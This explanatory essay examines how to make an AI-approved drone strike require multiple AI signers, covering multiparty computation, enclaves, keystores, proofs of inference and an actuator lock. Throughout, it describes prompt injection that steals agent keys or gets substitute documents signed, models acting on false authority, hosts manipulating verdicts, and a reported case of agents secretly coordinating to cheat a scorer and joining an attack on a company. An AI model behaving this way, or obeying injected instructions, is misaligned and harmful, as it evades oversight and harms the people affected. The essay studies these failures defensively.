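Suppose a decision needs three approvals, and each approval counts as 1 and each refusal as 0. The computers split their votes into shares and add them to get a hidden total, *s*. They jointly compute r × s × (s − 1) × (s − 2), where *r* is a random nonzero number that none of them knows. With zero, one or two approvals, the result is 0. With three or more, it is a random number that reveals only that the vote passed. A corrupt computer could pass the vote alone by entering 3 instead of 1, so the computers also check each vote *v* by computing v × (v − 1), which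 is zero only if *v* is 0 or 1.

Even a perfect protocol cannot hide what the result implies. If a vote that needs three of five approvals passes, two vendors that refused can tell each other how they voted and conclude that the other three all approved.

Secret voting is also hard to combine with joint signing. The lock checks only the signature, so three corrupt computers could skip the vote and sign. If only the systems that approved sign, whoever collects their contributions learns how they voted. To keep the votes secret, the computers that refused must also help to sign whenever the vote passes. Investigators would then have no signed record of which systems approved a wrongful strike. For a weapon, that record seems more important than protecting vendors from pressure.

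The case for secure multiparty computation is stronger when the evidence is private. An air force with radar tracks and an ally with satellite images may be unwilling to show their data to each other or to five AI companies. They could jointly compute whether both datasets show the target inside the authorized area, revealing only the answer.

Secure multiparty computation can add fairly little overhead if each party processes its own data in the ordinary way and the parties compute only the last step together. *Private Vertical Federated Inference for Time-Series* (2026) tests this arrangement on fraud data, and its largest model needs 19 megabytes of communication. The joint step took about 60 per cent of the running time when a message and its reply took 1 millisecond, and about 95 per cent when they took 40 milliseconds.

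Keeping fewer things secret also reduces communication between the servers. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug--Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) describes a small model that predicts how a drug interacts with a protein. When the drug, the protein and the model's weights are all secret, one prediction takes 90 rounds of messages, and each server sends 41.5 megabytes. When only the drug is secret and the model is designed for that, a prediction takes 37 rounds, and each server sends about half a megabyte. At 70 milliseconds per round, the messages would take about 6 seconds in the first case and under 3 in the second. A target check of similar size would fit easily into the drone's five-minute window.

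The protocol guarantees a correct calculation on whatever the parties enter, but it doesn't make the evidence true. A faction with lawful command could enter an invented radar track, and secrecy makes that lie harder to detect because nobody else can examine the track. Hiding the order itself would be worse. Brandão and Peralta describe signing a message that stays split among the signers, which adds significant overhead if they must also hash it jointly. The requester can avoid that overhead by handing out shares of a finished hash, but then the AI systems would be approving an order that none of them had read.

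### One model divided among several hosts

Multiparty computation can also keep the AI model hidden from each machine that runs it. The developer splits every weight into shares and gives one set to each of three hosts, which then run the model on split inputs. The verdict also comes out in shares, so no host can read it. The hosts can feed those shares into a joint signing calculation that produces a valid signature only if the verdict is to approve, and no host ever has the whole signing key.

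Splitting the weights does not by itself stop a host from changing the outcome. If 0 means refuse and 1 means approve, a host that adds 1 to its share of the verdict turns a refusal into an approval, without learning anything secret. Preventing this requires a protocol that checks the hosts' work. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems for running language models and similar models on hidden data. Of these, 55 assume that hosts follow the protocol but try to learn secrets. Only four guard against hosts that cheat, which Das and colleagues say adds substantial overhead.

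The best-known measurements therefore come from systems that lack a protection a weapon would need. Even without it, these systems are far slower than ordinary inference (running a trained model in the normal way). *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) reports one of the latest results, for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on two servers with one graphics processor each. Times in the table are per token (a word or part of a word) unless otherwise stated.

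| System | Model size | Set-up | Time | Data | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FuseFSS (2026) | 8 billion | two servers and a dealer | 10.6 s for one pass over 64 tokens | 160 GB of one-time keys | Ma and colleagues |
| BumbleBee (2025) | 7 billion | two parties, no graphics processors | 832 s | 5.6 GB exchanged | Das and colleagues |
| SIGMA (2024) | 7 to 13 billion | two servers and a dealer | 23–38 s | 12–19 GB exchanged, 255–419 GB of one-time keys | Das and colleagues |
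| PUMA (2023) | 7 billion | three parties on a fast local network | 164 s | 2.1 GB exchanged | Das and colleagues |
| Ordinary inference | 70 billion | one machine | tens of milliseconds | none between hosts | Das and colleagues |

The rows do not rank the systems. Das and colleagues found that only one of 1,891 possible pairs of systems had been tested under comparable conditions. Published figures for the same system also differ. For PUMA, *From Models to Services* (2026) gives about five minutes per token, whereas the 164-second figure excludes the time needed to read the prompt. For BumbleBee, *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) gives about 8 minutes rather than almost 14. These differences hardly matter, because the systems are so much slower than ordinary inference. For a 70-billion-parameter model, Das and colleagues project between two minutes and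 several hours per token. The largest model anyone has run with full protection has stayed at 13 billion parameters since 2024, while the largest public models have passed a trillion.

The tests also used very short inputs. In the FuseFSS results, each additional token of input added about 0.09 seconds and 1.6 gigabytes of keys. At that rate, an order with 2,000 tokens of evidence would take about three minutes and 3.3 terabytes of keys, for a one-word verdict from a small model. The actual figures would probably be higher, since part of the calculation grows with the square of the input's length. A model that reasoned for 500 tokens before answering would need about 23 hours at PUMA's speed, compared with less than a minute in ordinary use. FuseFSS treats the weights as public and hides only the input, so splitting the weights as well would add more overhead.

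Distance between the servers slows the computation further. Huang and colleagues report that BERT-Base, an older language model with only 110 million parameters, took 2.3 seconds to process one input with SIGMA on a local network, not counting preparation. They estimated that this would rise to 34 seconds with the same bandwidth but a round trip of 70 milliseconds. They treat the slower figure as the realistic one, because servers that share a building and a provider are hard to regard as independent. For the drone, putting all three hosts in one data centre would save time but might let one administrator collect every share. Better networks would not remove all of the delay. In *Federated Inference* (2026), a small neural network's running time rose from 0.4 to 75 milliseconds under multiparty computation, even with no network traffic.

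The one-time keys are another weak point. They must be created and delivered before each run, and in FuseFSS and SIGMA this is done by a dealer whom both servers must trust. Huang and colleagues found that a small image model's throughput fell from about six queries per second to 0.4 once its stored keys ran out. An intruder who could submit junk orders might use up the keys and leave none for a real order.

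If the developer lets the hosts have readable copies of the model, guarding against a single host altering it takes much less computation. Each of the three hosts runs the whole model normally and contributes its key share only if its own copy approves. A host that tampers with its copy can block a strike but cannot authorize one on its own. This takes three times as much computation as running the model once, rather than thousands of times as much. Splitting the weights makes sense only if the developer does not trust the hosts with them. Even then, the hosts could instead run the model in an enclave, a sealed-off area of a processor, which adds less than 7 per cent to the running time according to benchmarks cited in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*.

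### Three hosts and one wrong model

If three hosts in three countries jointly run one model, using a protocol that detects every attempt to cheat, the model can still mistake a bus for a missile launcher. The hosts would do every calculation correctly, the verdict would be to approve, and the drone would receive a valid signature and attack the bus.

A good protocol is supposed to give the same answer as ordinary inference, so it reproduces the model's mistakes. Ma and colleagues compared the two in 13 tests, and the accuracy never differed by more than 0.6 percentage points. When classifying text as positive or negative in sentiment, BERT-Base scored 89.33 per cent with both methods, so it got roughly one text in nine wrong.

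Having several models vote protects better against model mistakes than splitting one model across several hosts, but it protects less well against a compromised computer. If each of five models wrongly approves 10 per cent of bad orders and their mistakes are independent, three or more will approve the same bad order about 0.9 per cent of the time. One model split across three hosts would still approve 10 per cent, as would the five models if they all made the same mistakes. But each voting model runs on a single computer, and whoever controls that computer can replace the model's verdict.

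| What goes wrong | One model split among three hosts | Five models on one computer each, three must approve |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder controls one computer | cannot force approval if the protocol detects cheating, but can block it | controls one vote |
| One model misjudges the target | the drone fires | the other four can outvote it |
| A developer has built in a secret loyalty | the developer can control the verdict | the developer can control one vote |
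| One computer goes silent | no verdict if every share is necessary | the other four can still decide |

A design could combine the two by splitting each of the five models among three hosts, but that would take fifteen hosts and slow all five verdicts to the speeds measured above. For the drone, it makes more sense to use joint computation only for signing and for small checks on classified evidence, which take seconds, and to run the five models at normal speed on separate computers. The remaining difficulty is ensuring that each computer signs only when the right model has approved.

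## What it means for an AI system to sign

A language model cannot keep a secret key. It is a file of weights that a program combines with input text to produce more text. An operator could paste a key share into the model's instructions, but then anyone who got the model to repeat them would have the share. In practice the share is kept on the host, the computer that runs the model. The model produces a verdict such as "approve", and ordinary software on the host reads it and computes the signature.

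Keeping the share in an ordinary file on the host is risky even if everyone who runs the host is honest. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) describes how, in early 2026, an attacker stole private keys from OpenClaw, a widely used framework for AI agents, less than five minutes after a malicious email arrived. The agent could read the same files as the software around it, so instructions hidden in the email were enough to extract the keys.

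### Three events behind one signature

Suppose one developer's computer contributes to a release signature at 14:03. Any of these events could have produced its contribution:

- The model read the order and the evidence, and approved.
- The host used the key share without running the model.
- The host ran a different model, such as a copy that someone had retrained to approve everything.

With BLS, the contribution would be identical, bit for bit, in all three cases. With FROST, only the random one-time values would differ, and they reveal nothing about the model.

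The host can also run the right model but manipulate its verdict. It could tell the model that the order is part of a drill, leave out the photograph that shows a school, or keep asking until the answer is yes. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same order can get different verdicts. If a model approves a bad order in 10 per cent of independent runs, a host that asks ten times has a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one approval. A complete remedy would have to tie the signature to the weights, the instructions, the evidence and the number of attempts.

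### A hardware keystore

A hardware keystore is a chip or separate device that creates a private key internally and never exports it. Software sends the device the data to sign and a reference number for the key, and receives only the signature. An intruder who copies the host's disk and memory gets the reference number, which is useless without the device.

The device must support the signers' signature scheme. Sambrook and Sovio's prototype handles RSA and ECDSA, two common signature schemes, but not FROST or BLS. Five separate ECDSA keys could therefore go into existing devices, but shares of a FROST key would need devices that can compute FROST's partial signatures.

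A keystore protects the key from theft but not from misuse, because it signs any request that arrives through a valid session. Sambrook and Sovio measured this by letting three AI models use a keystore, usually emulated in software, and hiding instructions in documents that the models read. When the keystore was the only protection, this attack got a substitute document signed in 22.2 per cent of 72 trials.

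In their most reliable defence, the operator registers the hash of the approved document before the model reads anything, through a channel that the model cannot use. Software in front of the keystore then rejects any document with a different hash. None of the 72 substitution attempts succeeded against the protected system. A second AI model, which judged whether each request matched the user's intention, was much less reliable. It stopped the attack in all 60 trials when the substitute file had an unrelated name, but in another test, where the file had a plausible name, it approved the substitute in all 60 trials.

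Registering a hash would work for the drone, because the wording of a strike order is fixed before the five AI systems see it. A deceived model then could not get a different order signed. But the commander's staff would register the hash, so it would not protect against a commander who gives an unlawful order. The host can also still sign the registered order without querying the model.

Sambrook and Sovio also warn against letting ordinary command-line tools use the same key, since requests made that way skip all the checks. A maintenance account with access to the key share would create the same problem on the drone's hosts.

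### An enclave that releases the share to one model

An enclave can make use of the key share depend on the model. The processor prevents all other software, including the operating system and a cloud company's administration tools, from reading or changing what is inside the enclave. It can also provide attestation, a signed statement about which software the enclave is running. The share could reach the right model as follows:

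1. The developer publishes a hash of the program that runs the model. The program contains the model's fixed instructions and the expected hash of its weights.
2. The host starts the program in an enclave. The processor hashes the program as it loads, and the result is called the measurement. The program then hashes the weights file and stops if the hash is wrong.
3. The program creates a temporary key pair inside the enclave. The processor puts the measurement and the temporary public key in a report, which it signs with an attestation key derived from a secret built into the chip.
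4. Whoever releases the key share checks the report. The chip maker's certificates show that the attestation key belongs to a genuine processor, and the measurement shows which program is running.
5. If both are correct, the releaser encrypts the share with the temporary public key, so that only the program in that enclave can decrypt it.
6. When an order arrives, the program runs the model and uses the share only if the verdict is to approve.

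The host can no longer sign without running the model, because the share is available only inside the enclave. It also cannot substitute another model, because the program would detect the wrong hash and stop. To prevent the host from asking about the same order repeatedly, the program could keep a list of orders it has already judged. The list must survive a restart, or the host could erase it by switching the machine off and on.

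A correct measurement identifies the model but doesn't show that it is trustworthy. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on one processor maker's enclaves, explains that the technology protects the environment a program runs in, not the program itself. A model with a secret loyalty would pass every check. The host still chooses which evidence goes into the enclave.

With enclaves, everyone also has to trust the chip maker. According to the primer, AMD's customers rely on the company to have built no backdoor into the chip, keep its root keys safe, write firmware without exploitable flaws and distribute authentic certificates. If all five hosts used AMD processors, someone who stole those root keys might be able to fake attestations for all of them.

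With a three-of-five quorum, no chip maker should supply more than two hosts, so the hosts must come from at least three makers. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, lists four major enclave designs: two from Intel, one from AMD and one from Arm. Sakurai could test Arm's design only in emulation because no production hardware was available. With only Intel and AMD to choose from, one of them would supply at least three of the five hosts.

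### When the attacker owns the machine

Researchers have published several practical attacks on enclaves since 2025. Sakurai explains that someone with physical access to a machine can use them to read an enclave's memory and, on some processors, to take the attestation key and forge reports. Forged reports could cause a releaser to send the key share to the attacker's program. *AMD SEV-SNP* describes these results as confirming that the technology does not promise to prevent physical attacks.

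Attackers do not always need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracted a root attestation secret from one generation of AMD server processors.

Enclaves are still useful against a dishonest cloud administrator or a remote intruder, which is what most customers want them for. But in the drone example, the machines' owner may want a false approval. If the defence ministry kept all five hosts in its own data centre, a faction in control of the ministry could give its engineers unlimited time with every machine. If each developer kept its own host instead, a developer that broke into its own enclave would gain only one share. Enclaves therefore work best alongside separate custody and are a poor replacement for it.

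Sakurai proposes that the organization running a machine should sign a certificate for the unique identifier of the machine's chip. Anyone checking an attestation can then compare the identifier in the certificate with the one in the attestation evidence. This would prevent an attacker from passing off a machine in a workshop as one in a guarded data centre, and the check adds about 5 milliseconds. The scheme assumes that attackers cannot reach the organization's own machines. For a weapon, the certificate would show which organization guards each host, but that organization might itself be the adversary.

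### A proof of inference

A proof of inference is mathematical evidence that a particular model produced a particular output. The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights, similar to a hash. The host then runs the model, writes out the entire calculation as a series of additions and multiplications, and uses it to compute a short proof that these weights, given this order and evidence, lead to this verdict. A checker can verify the proof without trusting the host's processor or repeating the calculation, and a zero-knowledge proof also keeps the weights secret. If the host changed the weights or invented the verdict, it could not practically produce a valid proof.

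*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) accepts either an enclave's attestation or a zero-knowledge proof as evidence that a computation ran correctly on approved code. The proof is much slower to produce, because proving a calculation takes far more computing than performing it, and a large model performs billions of multiplications for every word it reads or writes. An enclave is therefore the more realistic choice for a large model that must judge pages of evidence within five minutes.

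A check that takes less computation is possible if the developer will share the weights. A second party runs the same model on the same input and compares the verdicts. An honest host could occasionally fail this test. Sambrook and Sovio note that a model's output may vary slightly between runs, even with random word choice switched off, because of small differences in how computers round numbers.

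A proof has no effect unless something requires it, because a host that holds the share in the ordinary way can sign without producing one. The keystore could check the proof before using the share, or the lock on the drone could require it along with the signature. If the lock checks the proof, it has to store a commitment for each of the five models, and someone has to replace a model's commitment whenever the developer updates that model.

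| What the host tries to do | Keystore alone | Enclave that nobody has broken | Keystore that requires a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the key share | prevented | prevented | prevented |
| Sign without running the model | possible | prevented | prevented |
| Run a different model | possible | prevented | prevented |
| Give the right model false evidence | possible | possible | possible |

### What a valid joint signature proves

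If all five hosts are honest and the drone receives a valid signature, at least three of the models must have approved exactly this command, but the target may still be a bus. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, Bhattarai and Vu (2026) distinguish authorization security, which means preventing actions that the policy forbids, from overall safety, which also covers harm from permitted actions. They argue that a fixed gate outside the AI model can guarantee authorization security however misleading the model's input is, but it cannot guarantee overall safety.

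The same limit applies to human signers. In *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, Fernandez (2026) designs signed records of human decisions about AI agents and notes that a person with a valid key can sign a malicious decision and the signature will still pass verification. The signature helps establish responsibility afterwards, since that person cannot plausibly deny having signed. A threshold signature lacks even this benefit because it doesn't record who took part.

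*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on the gap between authorization and truth. In the main example, an AI agent is falsely told that a 100-dollar expense claim has been approved. The agent can request payment, but a payment tool first checks whether enough authorized signers have approved.

They define the authority cut as the smallest number of independent signers that an adversary must compromise to produce a valid proof of a false claim. For a simple quorum, it equals the number of signatures required, which is three for the drone. This assumes that each signer controls its own key, that honest signers never endorse unsupported claims and that nobody tampers with the checker. If one cloud administrator can use the key shares on three of the drone's hosts, an adversary needs to compromise only that administrator.

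In one experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave each of four models 240 false claims with invalid proofs. Nemotron 3 Super requested the protected action in 52.1 per cent of trials and Llama 4 Maverick in 54.2 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent for GPT-5.4 and none for Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers had built the tool to reject every invalid proof, so it carried out none of these requests. Without that check, Nemotron and Llama would have acted on about half of the false claims.

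In another experiment, some of the signers were compromised. No false claim led to action when too few were compromised to produce a valid proof, but every false claim did when enough were, because the signatures were valid and the tool could not check the facts. The experiment included only Llama because the other models tested had failed the entry requirements, which tended to exclude cautious models. The 100 per cent figure therefore shows what the gate lets through, but it is a poor guide to how other models would behave.

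Knowing that a message comes from someone in authority may also make a model less careful. In an earlier experiment by the same team, authenticated messages with delegated authority made Claude Sonnet 5 and Nemotron between 33 and 42 percentage points more likely to choose the protected action when the claim was false. The increase was similar when the claim was true, so the models became more trusting but no better at telling true claims from false ones. A later test that showed only the sender's identity found no general increase. Every real strike order will carry a commander's authority, so developers should test whether that authority alone makes their systems more willing to approve.

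Excessive caution is also a problem. In one test with a two-of-three rule, Claude chose the protected action in only 0.8 per cent of the cases where the claim was true, and a drone with approvers that cautious would almost never fire.

The tasks in these experiments were artificial, and the models requested actions while simulated signers supplied the approvals. Zhu and colleagues therefore provide good evidence about what a signature check can and cannot stop, but little about how well AI systems decide what to approve.

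### How well a panel of AI approvers judges

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) tested the use of AI systems to approve changes to cloud computing systems. One AI agent proposes a change, such as deleting old backups, and several others examine the proposal and its evidence. The examiners use different models and have different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator. Each signs its vote, and a gate makes the change only if the votes satisfy a fixed rule.

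He and Yu wrote 500 scenarios, of which 310 were safe, 150 unsafe and 40 ambiguous. They used 100 to adjust the system and kept the other 400 for testing. The main results exclude the ambiguous cases and cover five runs of each remaining test scenario, for a total of 1,850 trials.

| Method | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes refused |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, no AI judgement | 34.7% | 2.1% |
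| One AI agent checking its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel using one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Panel using different models | 0.3% | 3.1% |

In the 600 trials with unsafe changes, the single agent approved the change in about 111 and the mixed panel in about two. The panel blocked 3.1 per cent of safe changes, or about one in 32, which was fewer than the single agent blocked but more than the fixed rules did.

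The median delay ranged from 1.45 seconds for low-risk changes, which two examiners judged, to 4.12 seconds for high-risk changes, which seven judged. Either delay would fit easily within the drone's five-minute window. For comparison, He and Yu give a median of 12 minutes for human review, which they assumed rather than measured.

The panel that used only one model did slightly worse than the single agent at stopping unsafe changes, so extra votes from the same model seem to add little protection. However, the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of diversity, because the one-model panel used a small, fast model, while the mixed panel also had two frontier models. A panel made up entirely of one frontier model would have been a fairer test.

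He and Yu also removed parts of the system one at a time. Removing diversity of both models and roles raised unsafe approvals to 6.9 per cent, but giving every examiner a generic role raised them to 14.8 per cent. These results, which He and Yu call preliminary, are hard to reconcile.

The 0.3 per cent figure also doesn't apply to a simple three-of-five vote, because the rule that produced it gives more weight to examiners that have proved reliable and lets those in critical roles veto a change when they are confident it is unsafe. Without the veto, unsafe approvals rose to 3.7 per cent. If five systems each approved 18.5 per cent of unsafe orders and erred independently, three or more would approve about 4.7 per cent of them, which is about a quarter of the single-system rate but still far above 0.3 per cent.

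There are several other reasons for caution. He and Yu both work at OpenKedge, whose framework the prototype extends. They generated the scenarios from templates, checked the labels themselves and did not name the models. The templates cover databases, access permissions and Kubernetes, a system for managing cloud software, but no physical equipment. Leaving out ambiguous cases matters even more for weapons, because the hardest targeting decisions often involve missing or conflicting evidence.

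He and Yu's method of recording votes would be useful for the drone. Each examiner signs a record of its vote, its confidence, its identity and the hashes of the proposal and the evidence. These records differ, so He and Yu combine the signatures as a BLS aggregate. A threshold signature scheme cannot combine them, because it requires every signer to sign the same message. The separate signature that each of the drone's hosts adds for investigators should therefore also cover the evidence that its system saw.

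### How the signers could fail together

Models from different developers may still make the same mistakes, because they learn from much of the same public text and developers often use similar training methods and tests. The problem is older than language models. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, which He and Yu cite, programs written independently by different people still tended to fail on the same inputs.

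He and Yu estimated how much shared mistakes would weaken their panel by resampling its results with different degrees of correlation. The panel approved 0.1 per cent of unsafe changes when failures were uncorrelated, 0.8 per cent at a correlation of 0.5, and 8.4 per cent when failures were fully correlated. This exercise tests the voting rule and does not measure how strongly real models' failures are linked. He and Yu also acknowledge that their method, which compares examiners in pairs, could miss failures shared by three or more, which are the failures that matter most for a three-of-five weapon.

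If all five models rely on the same radar track, a false track can mislead them all, however different they are. Salfeld-Nebgen suggests collecting signed facts from separate authorities. Before an AI agent may prescribe a controlled drug, for example, one source confirms the patient's record, another checks for drug interactions and a third confirms the prescriber's licence. Each signed fact expires and carries a random identifier for one action, so nobody can reuse it for another. For the drone, a radar unit could sign the track, a satellite operator the image, and a humanitarian agency a current list of schools and hospitals.

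The faction behind the strike would then have to corrupt or deceive several sources. But as Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges, a signature shows only that a source made a statement, and a compromised source can sign a false one. A true statement can also go out of date before the strike. The school may be empty when the satellite operator signs the image and full ten minutes later.

Giving each AI system different evidence would make the systems more independent, but it could also hide the decisive fact from most of them. If only one of the five sees the list of schools, the other four can outvote it. It seems better to give all five systems all the evidence, or to let a system with special information veto the strike. The ordinary three-of-five rule doesn't give any single system a veto, so the lock would also have to require that system's signature.

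The evidence can also contain instructions. Bhattarai and Vu argue that training alone cannot guarantee that a model will treat a document purely as information, because the model processes trusted commands and untrusted text in the same way. Someone could hide an instruction to approve in an intercepted message, and all five systems would read it. He and Yu expect an attack written for one model to work less well on others, but they don't test this in their evaluation.

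The signers might also coordinate. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a test of hacking skills with tens of thousands of AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through a shared software package repository that was not designed to keep its users' activity separate. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat the automated scorer. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

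The incident is a warning about isolation, but it doesn't predict how the drone's systems would behave. The agents all came from OpenAI, used the company's infrastructure and often had the same goal of getting a passing score on an impossible task. Five systems from rival developers would have less in common, and the incident doesn't show that they would cooperate. Redwood Research, which contributed a researcher to the investigation, attributes only about 5 per cent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, so most of it came from other OpenAI models. METR also had to use AI agents that were often unreliable to analyse much of the data.

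AI systems can communicate through a shared service that nobody thinks of as a means of communication. The drone's five systems might share an evidence store, an event log or a coordinator that relays messages between hosts. Signing doesn't require the models to exchange any text, so each host can pass on only the numbers that the signing protocol needs and keep its model's written reasons hidden from the other four models until the order has expired.

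## The lock at the actuator

When three of the five hosts have signed the strike order, the drone receives a short message with a signature attached. The lock that checks the signature can be a small computer separate from the one that flies the drone. It stores the root public key, the drone's identity number and a counter, has its own clock, and controls a switch in the wire that carries current to the release mechanism. The flight computer can pass messages to the lock but cannot close the switch.

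### The fields of a command

An order such as "strike the launcher" is too vague for a lock to check. The message that the AI systems sign needs at least five fields, each to prevent a particular misuse.

| Field | Example | Misuse that it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Device | drone 17 | sending one approved command to the whole fleet |
| Action | release one munition | turning approval for a self-test into a release |
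| Area | within 200 metres of a stated point | carrying the munition to another target |
| Time window | 14:02 to 14:07 | holding the command back until next week |
| Counter | 42 | using the same command twice |

The signature covers all five fields together, so nobody can combine the area from one approved order with the time window from another. Packed tightly, the fields take about 31 bytes and an Ed25519 signature adds 64. A radio link of 9,600 bits per second carries that in under a tenth of a second.

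When the message arrives, the lock works through these steps and stops at the first failure:

1. It confirms that the message has exactly the expected length and layout. Attackers often break into computers through mistakes in the code that reads incoming data, and a fixed layout keeps that code short.
2. It checks the signature against the root public key.
3. It compares the device number with its own and confirms that the action is one it can perform.
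4. It checks that its clock reads between 14:02 and 14:07.
5. It checks that the drone is inside the area.
6. It checks that the counter is higher than the last one it accepted, and writes the new value to permanent memory.
7. It closes the switch briefly, then opens it again.

The lock must check the signature before it updates the counter. Otherwise anyone with a radio could send an unsigned message numbered four billion, and the lock would reject every genuine command afterwards. It must also save the new counter before it closes the switch. Otherwise, on a drone with several munitions, someone could cut the power just after a release, restart the lock with the old value and use the command again. With this order, a power failure between saving the counter and closing the switch wastes an approved command, and the AI systems have to approve another.

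The position check is the weakest of these. If the flight computer supplies the position, whoever controls its software can falsely report that the drone is over the approved area. A satellite receiver inside the lock would remove that dependence, but a false satellite signal could still make it compute the wrong position. The lock also cannot determine what the munition will hit.

### What a captured drone gives away

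Many simpler devices authenticate commands with a secret that the sender and receiver share. The receiver checks a command by repeating the sender's calculation, so any device that can check commands can also create them. If a fleet shared one secret, an enemy who captured a single drone could command all the others. Giving each drone its own secret would limit the damage, but somebody would have to guard thousands of secrets.

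A lock that stores only a public key avoids both problems. The key still needs protection from replacement, because anyone who overwrites it can make that drone obey different signers. Deciding who installs the original key is part of deciding who controls the whole system.

A drone that sends signed reports needs its own private key, separate from the signers' key and different on every drone. Someone who extracts it can then falsely report that this drone has released its munition, but cannot forge another drone's reports or command any drone to release its munition.

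### Recorded and delayed commands

A signature stays valid after it is used, so an enemy who records a signed command can transmit it again. The counter blocks a command that the lock has already accepted, but not one that never arrived. Suppose someone jams the link at 14:03 and keeps a copy of the command. The commander calls off the strike, and at 14:30 the copy reaches the drone. The lock has not accepted that counter value before, so only the time window, which expired at 14:07, prevents the release. If the lock checked the time window but not the counter, anyone with a copy could repeat the command until 14:07.

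Time windows depend on the lock's clock. If the lock sets its clock from satellite signals, someone who fakes those signals can turn it back to 14:05 and make the old command valid again. A clock that runs independently and cannot be set back is safer, although it will drift.

The lock could check freshness without a clock by issuing a random number that the AI systems must include in the message they sign. An old command would contain the wrong number. This method requires a working two-way link and one more exchange of messages, and a drone that transmits may give away its position. Where those drawbacks are acceptable, it seems the better method for single shots, since a five-minute window leaves plenty of time for the exchange.

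### Every path to the mechanism

None of these checks matters if current can reach the release mechanism by another route. Security engineers use the term complete mediation for the requirement that every request for a protected action pass through the check, even for trusted users or in unusual circumstances. On a drone, the other routes are likely to be useful ones, such as a test connector for the ground crew, an emergency jettison button or a backup circuit in case the lock fails. Each would need to go through the same switch.

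The lock should control a switch at the last point through which the current must flow, as close to the mechanism as the engineers can put it. If the lock only sends an "approved" message to a weapons computer, which then fires, that computer can fire without the message.

### A substation where breakers wait for two relays

The working system most similar to this lock protects electrical substations. *Real-Time Byzantine Resilience for Power Grid Substations* (Bommareddy, Qian and colleagues, 2022) describes the system, which comes from Johns Hopkins University and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL). It protects equipment such as high-voltage transformers, which cost millions of dollars and take over a year to replace. A protective relay measures current and voltage, and when it detects a dangerous fault, it signals a circuit breaker to trip, or disconnect the power. An intruder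 who controls the relay can let a transformer burn by withholding that signal, or cause a blackout by sending it when there is no fault.

Operators may install several relays for the same job and let each trip the breaker alone. This guards against a relay that fails to act, but it also gives an intruder more relays to cause a blackout with. In the new system, the breaker acts only when *f* + 1 relays order the same action at about the same time, where *f* is the most relays that intruders might control. At least one of those relays is therefore not under their control.

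The system needs 2*f* + *k* + 1 relays, where *k* is the number that may be restarting at once. If *f* relays are hostile and *k* are restarting, *f* + 1 sound ones remain, just enough to act. The researchers built a version with *f* and *k* both equal to 1, so it has four relays and any two can trip the breaker.

General-purpose agreement protocols would need 3*f* + 2*k* + 1 relays, or six, at tens of thousands of dollars each. They also take time, because they make all the computers agree on the order of every command. A breaker's correct position depends only on the latest command, so it doesn't need this agreement. Clavin, Huang and colleagues (2021) studied such protocols for the same kind of relay in *A Framework for Evaluating BFT*. By their formulas, with four computers of which one may be hostile, the busiest computer must create or check seven signatures per request in PBFT, a classic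 protocol, and 17 in Prime, which was designed to perform well under attack.

The formula for the number of relays also applies to the drone's three-of-five scheme, which can tolerate two compromised systems only while every host is running. If one host is down for an update and the two compromised systems refuse to sign, the remaining two cannot reach the quorum of three. Tolerating the outage as well takes a sixth system.

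Each relay regularly restarts from a clean copy of its software, with new keys and a varied version of the code. An intruder must therefore take over more than *f* relays within one cycle of restarts. The project's page, *Real-Time Byzantine Resilient Systems*, explains that the variation matters because one exploit works against every machine that runs the same programs in the same environment. Restarting the drone's hosts in the same way would remove an intruder, but not a secret loyalty in a model's weights.

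The substation is also an example of complete mediation. Commercial relays and breakers exchange messages that have no protection against forgery. Bommareddy's team attached a small computer to each relay and another to the breaker, and confined the unprotected messages to the direct wires between each device and its computer. Everything on the shared network uses the protected protocols. The relays and breakers needed no changes, which makes the system easier to install, but the breaker still acts on any message that arrives on its own short wire.

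### Counting signatures or combining them first

The team built two ways for the relays to prove that they agree. In the Arbiter Protocol, each relay's computer signs a message containing the word "trip" and the current time, and sends it to the breaker's computer. That computer checks that the signature is valid and that the time is within one millisecond of its own clock. When it has valid messages from *f* + 1 different relays, it trips the breaker and sends a signed acknowledgement. The relays send a newly signed message every millisecond until the acknowledgement arrives.

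The designers considered having the breaker issue random numbers instead of relying on clocks. They rejected this because it would add either an extra exchange of messages before each action or a constant stream of numbers, and relays that operate several breakers would need a number from each. Substations already keep their clocks synchronized to within a microsecond, so a one-millisecond tolerance is easy to meet.

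In the Peer Protocol, the relays combine partial signatures among themselves and send the breaker one threshold signature. This works only if they all sign exactly the same message, including the timestamp. Because two clocks never read exactly the same time, the relays round to the nearest millisecond. The rounded times can still differ, since a clock that reads 500.4 milliseconds rounds to 500 while one that reads 500.6 rounds to 501. Each relay therefore signs twice, once for the current millisecond and once for the next. The relay with the slower clock produces partial signatures for 500 and 501, the one with the faster clock produces them for 501 and 502, and the two for 501 combine.

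The drone's AI systems don't need this trick when a commander's software has already fixed the wording of the order. They would need something like it if they started the action themselves, as in an interceptor that fires at incoming missiles, because five systems tracking the same missile will calculate slightly different positions and their messages will differ. Rounding two coordinates as well as the time would require eight partial signatures from each system instead of two. It is probably simpler for one system to propose the exact wording and the others to sign it, though this takes another exchange of messages.

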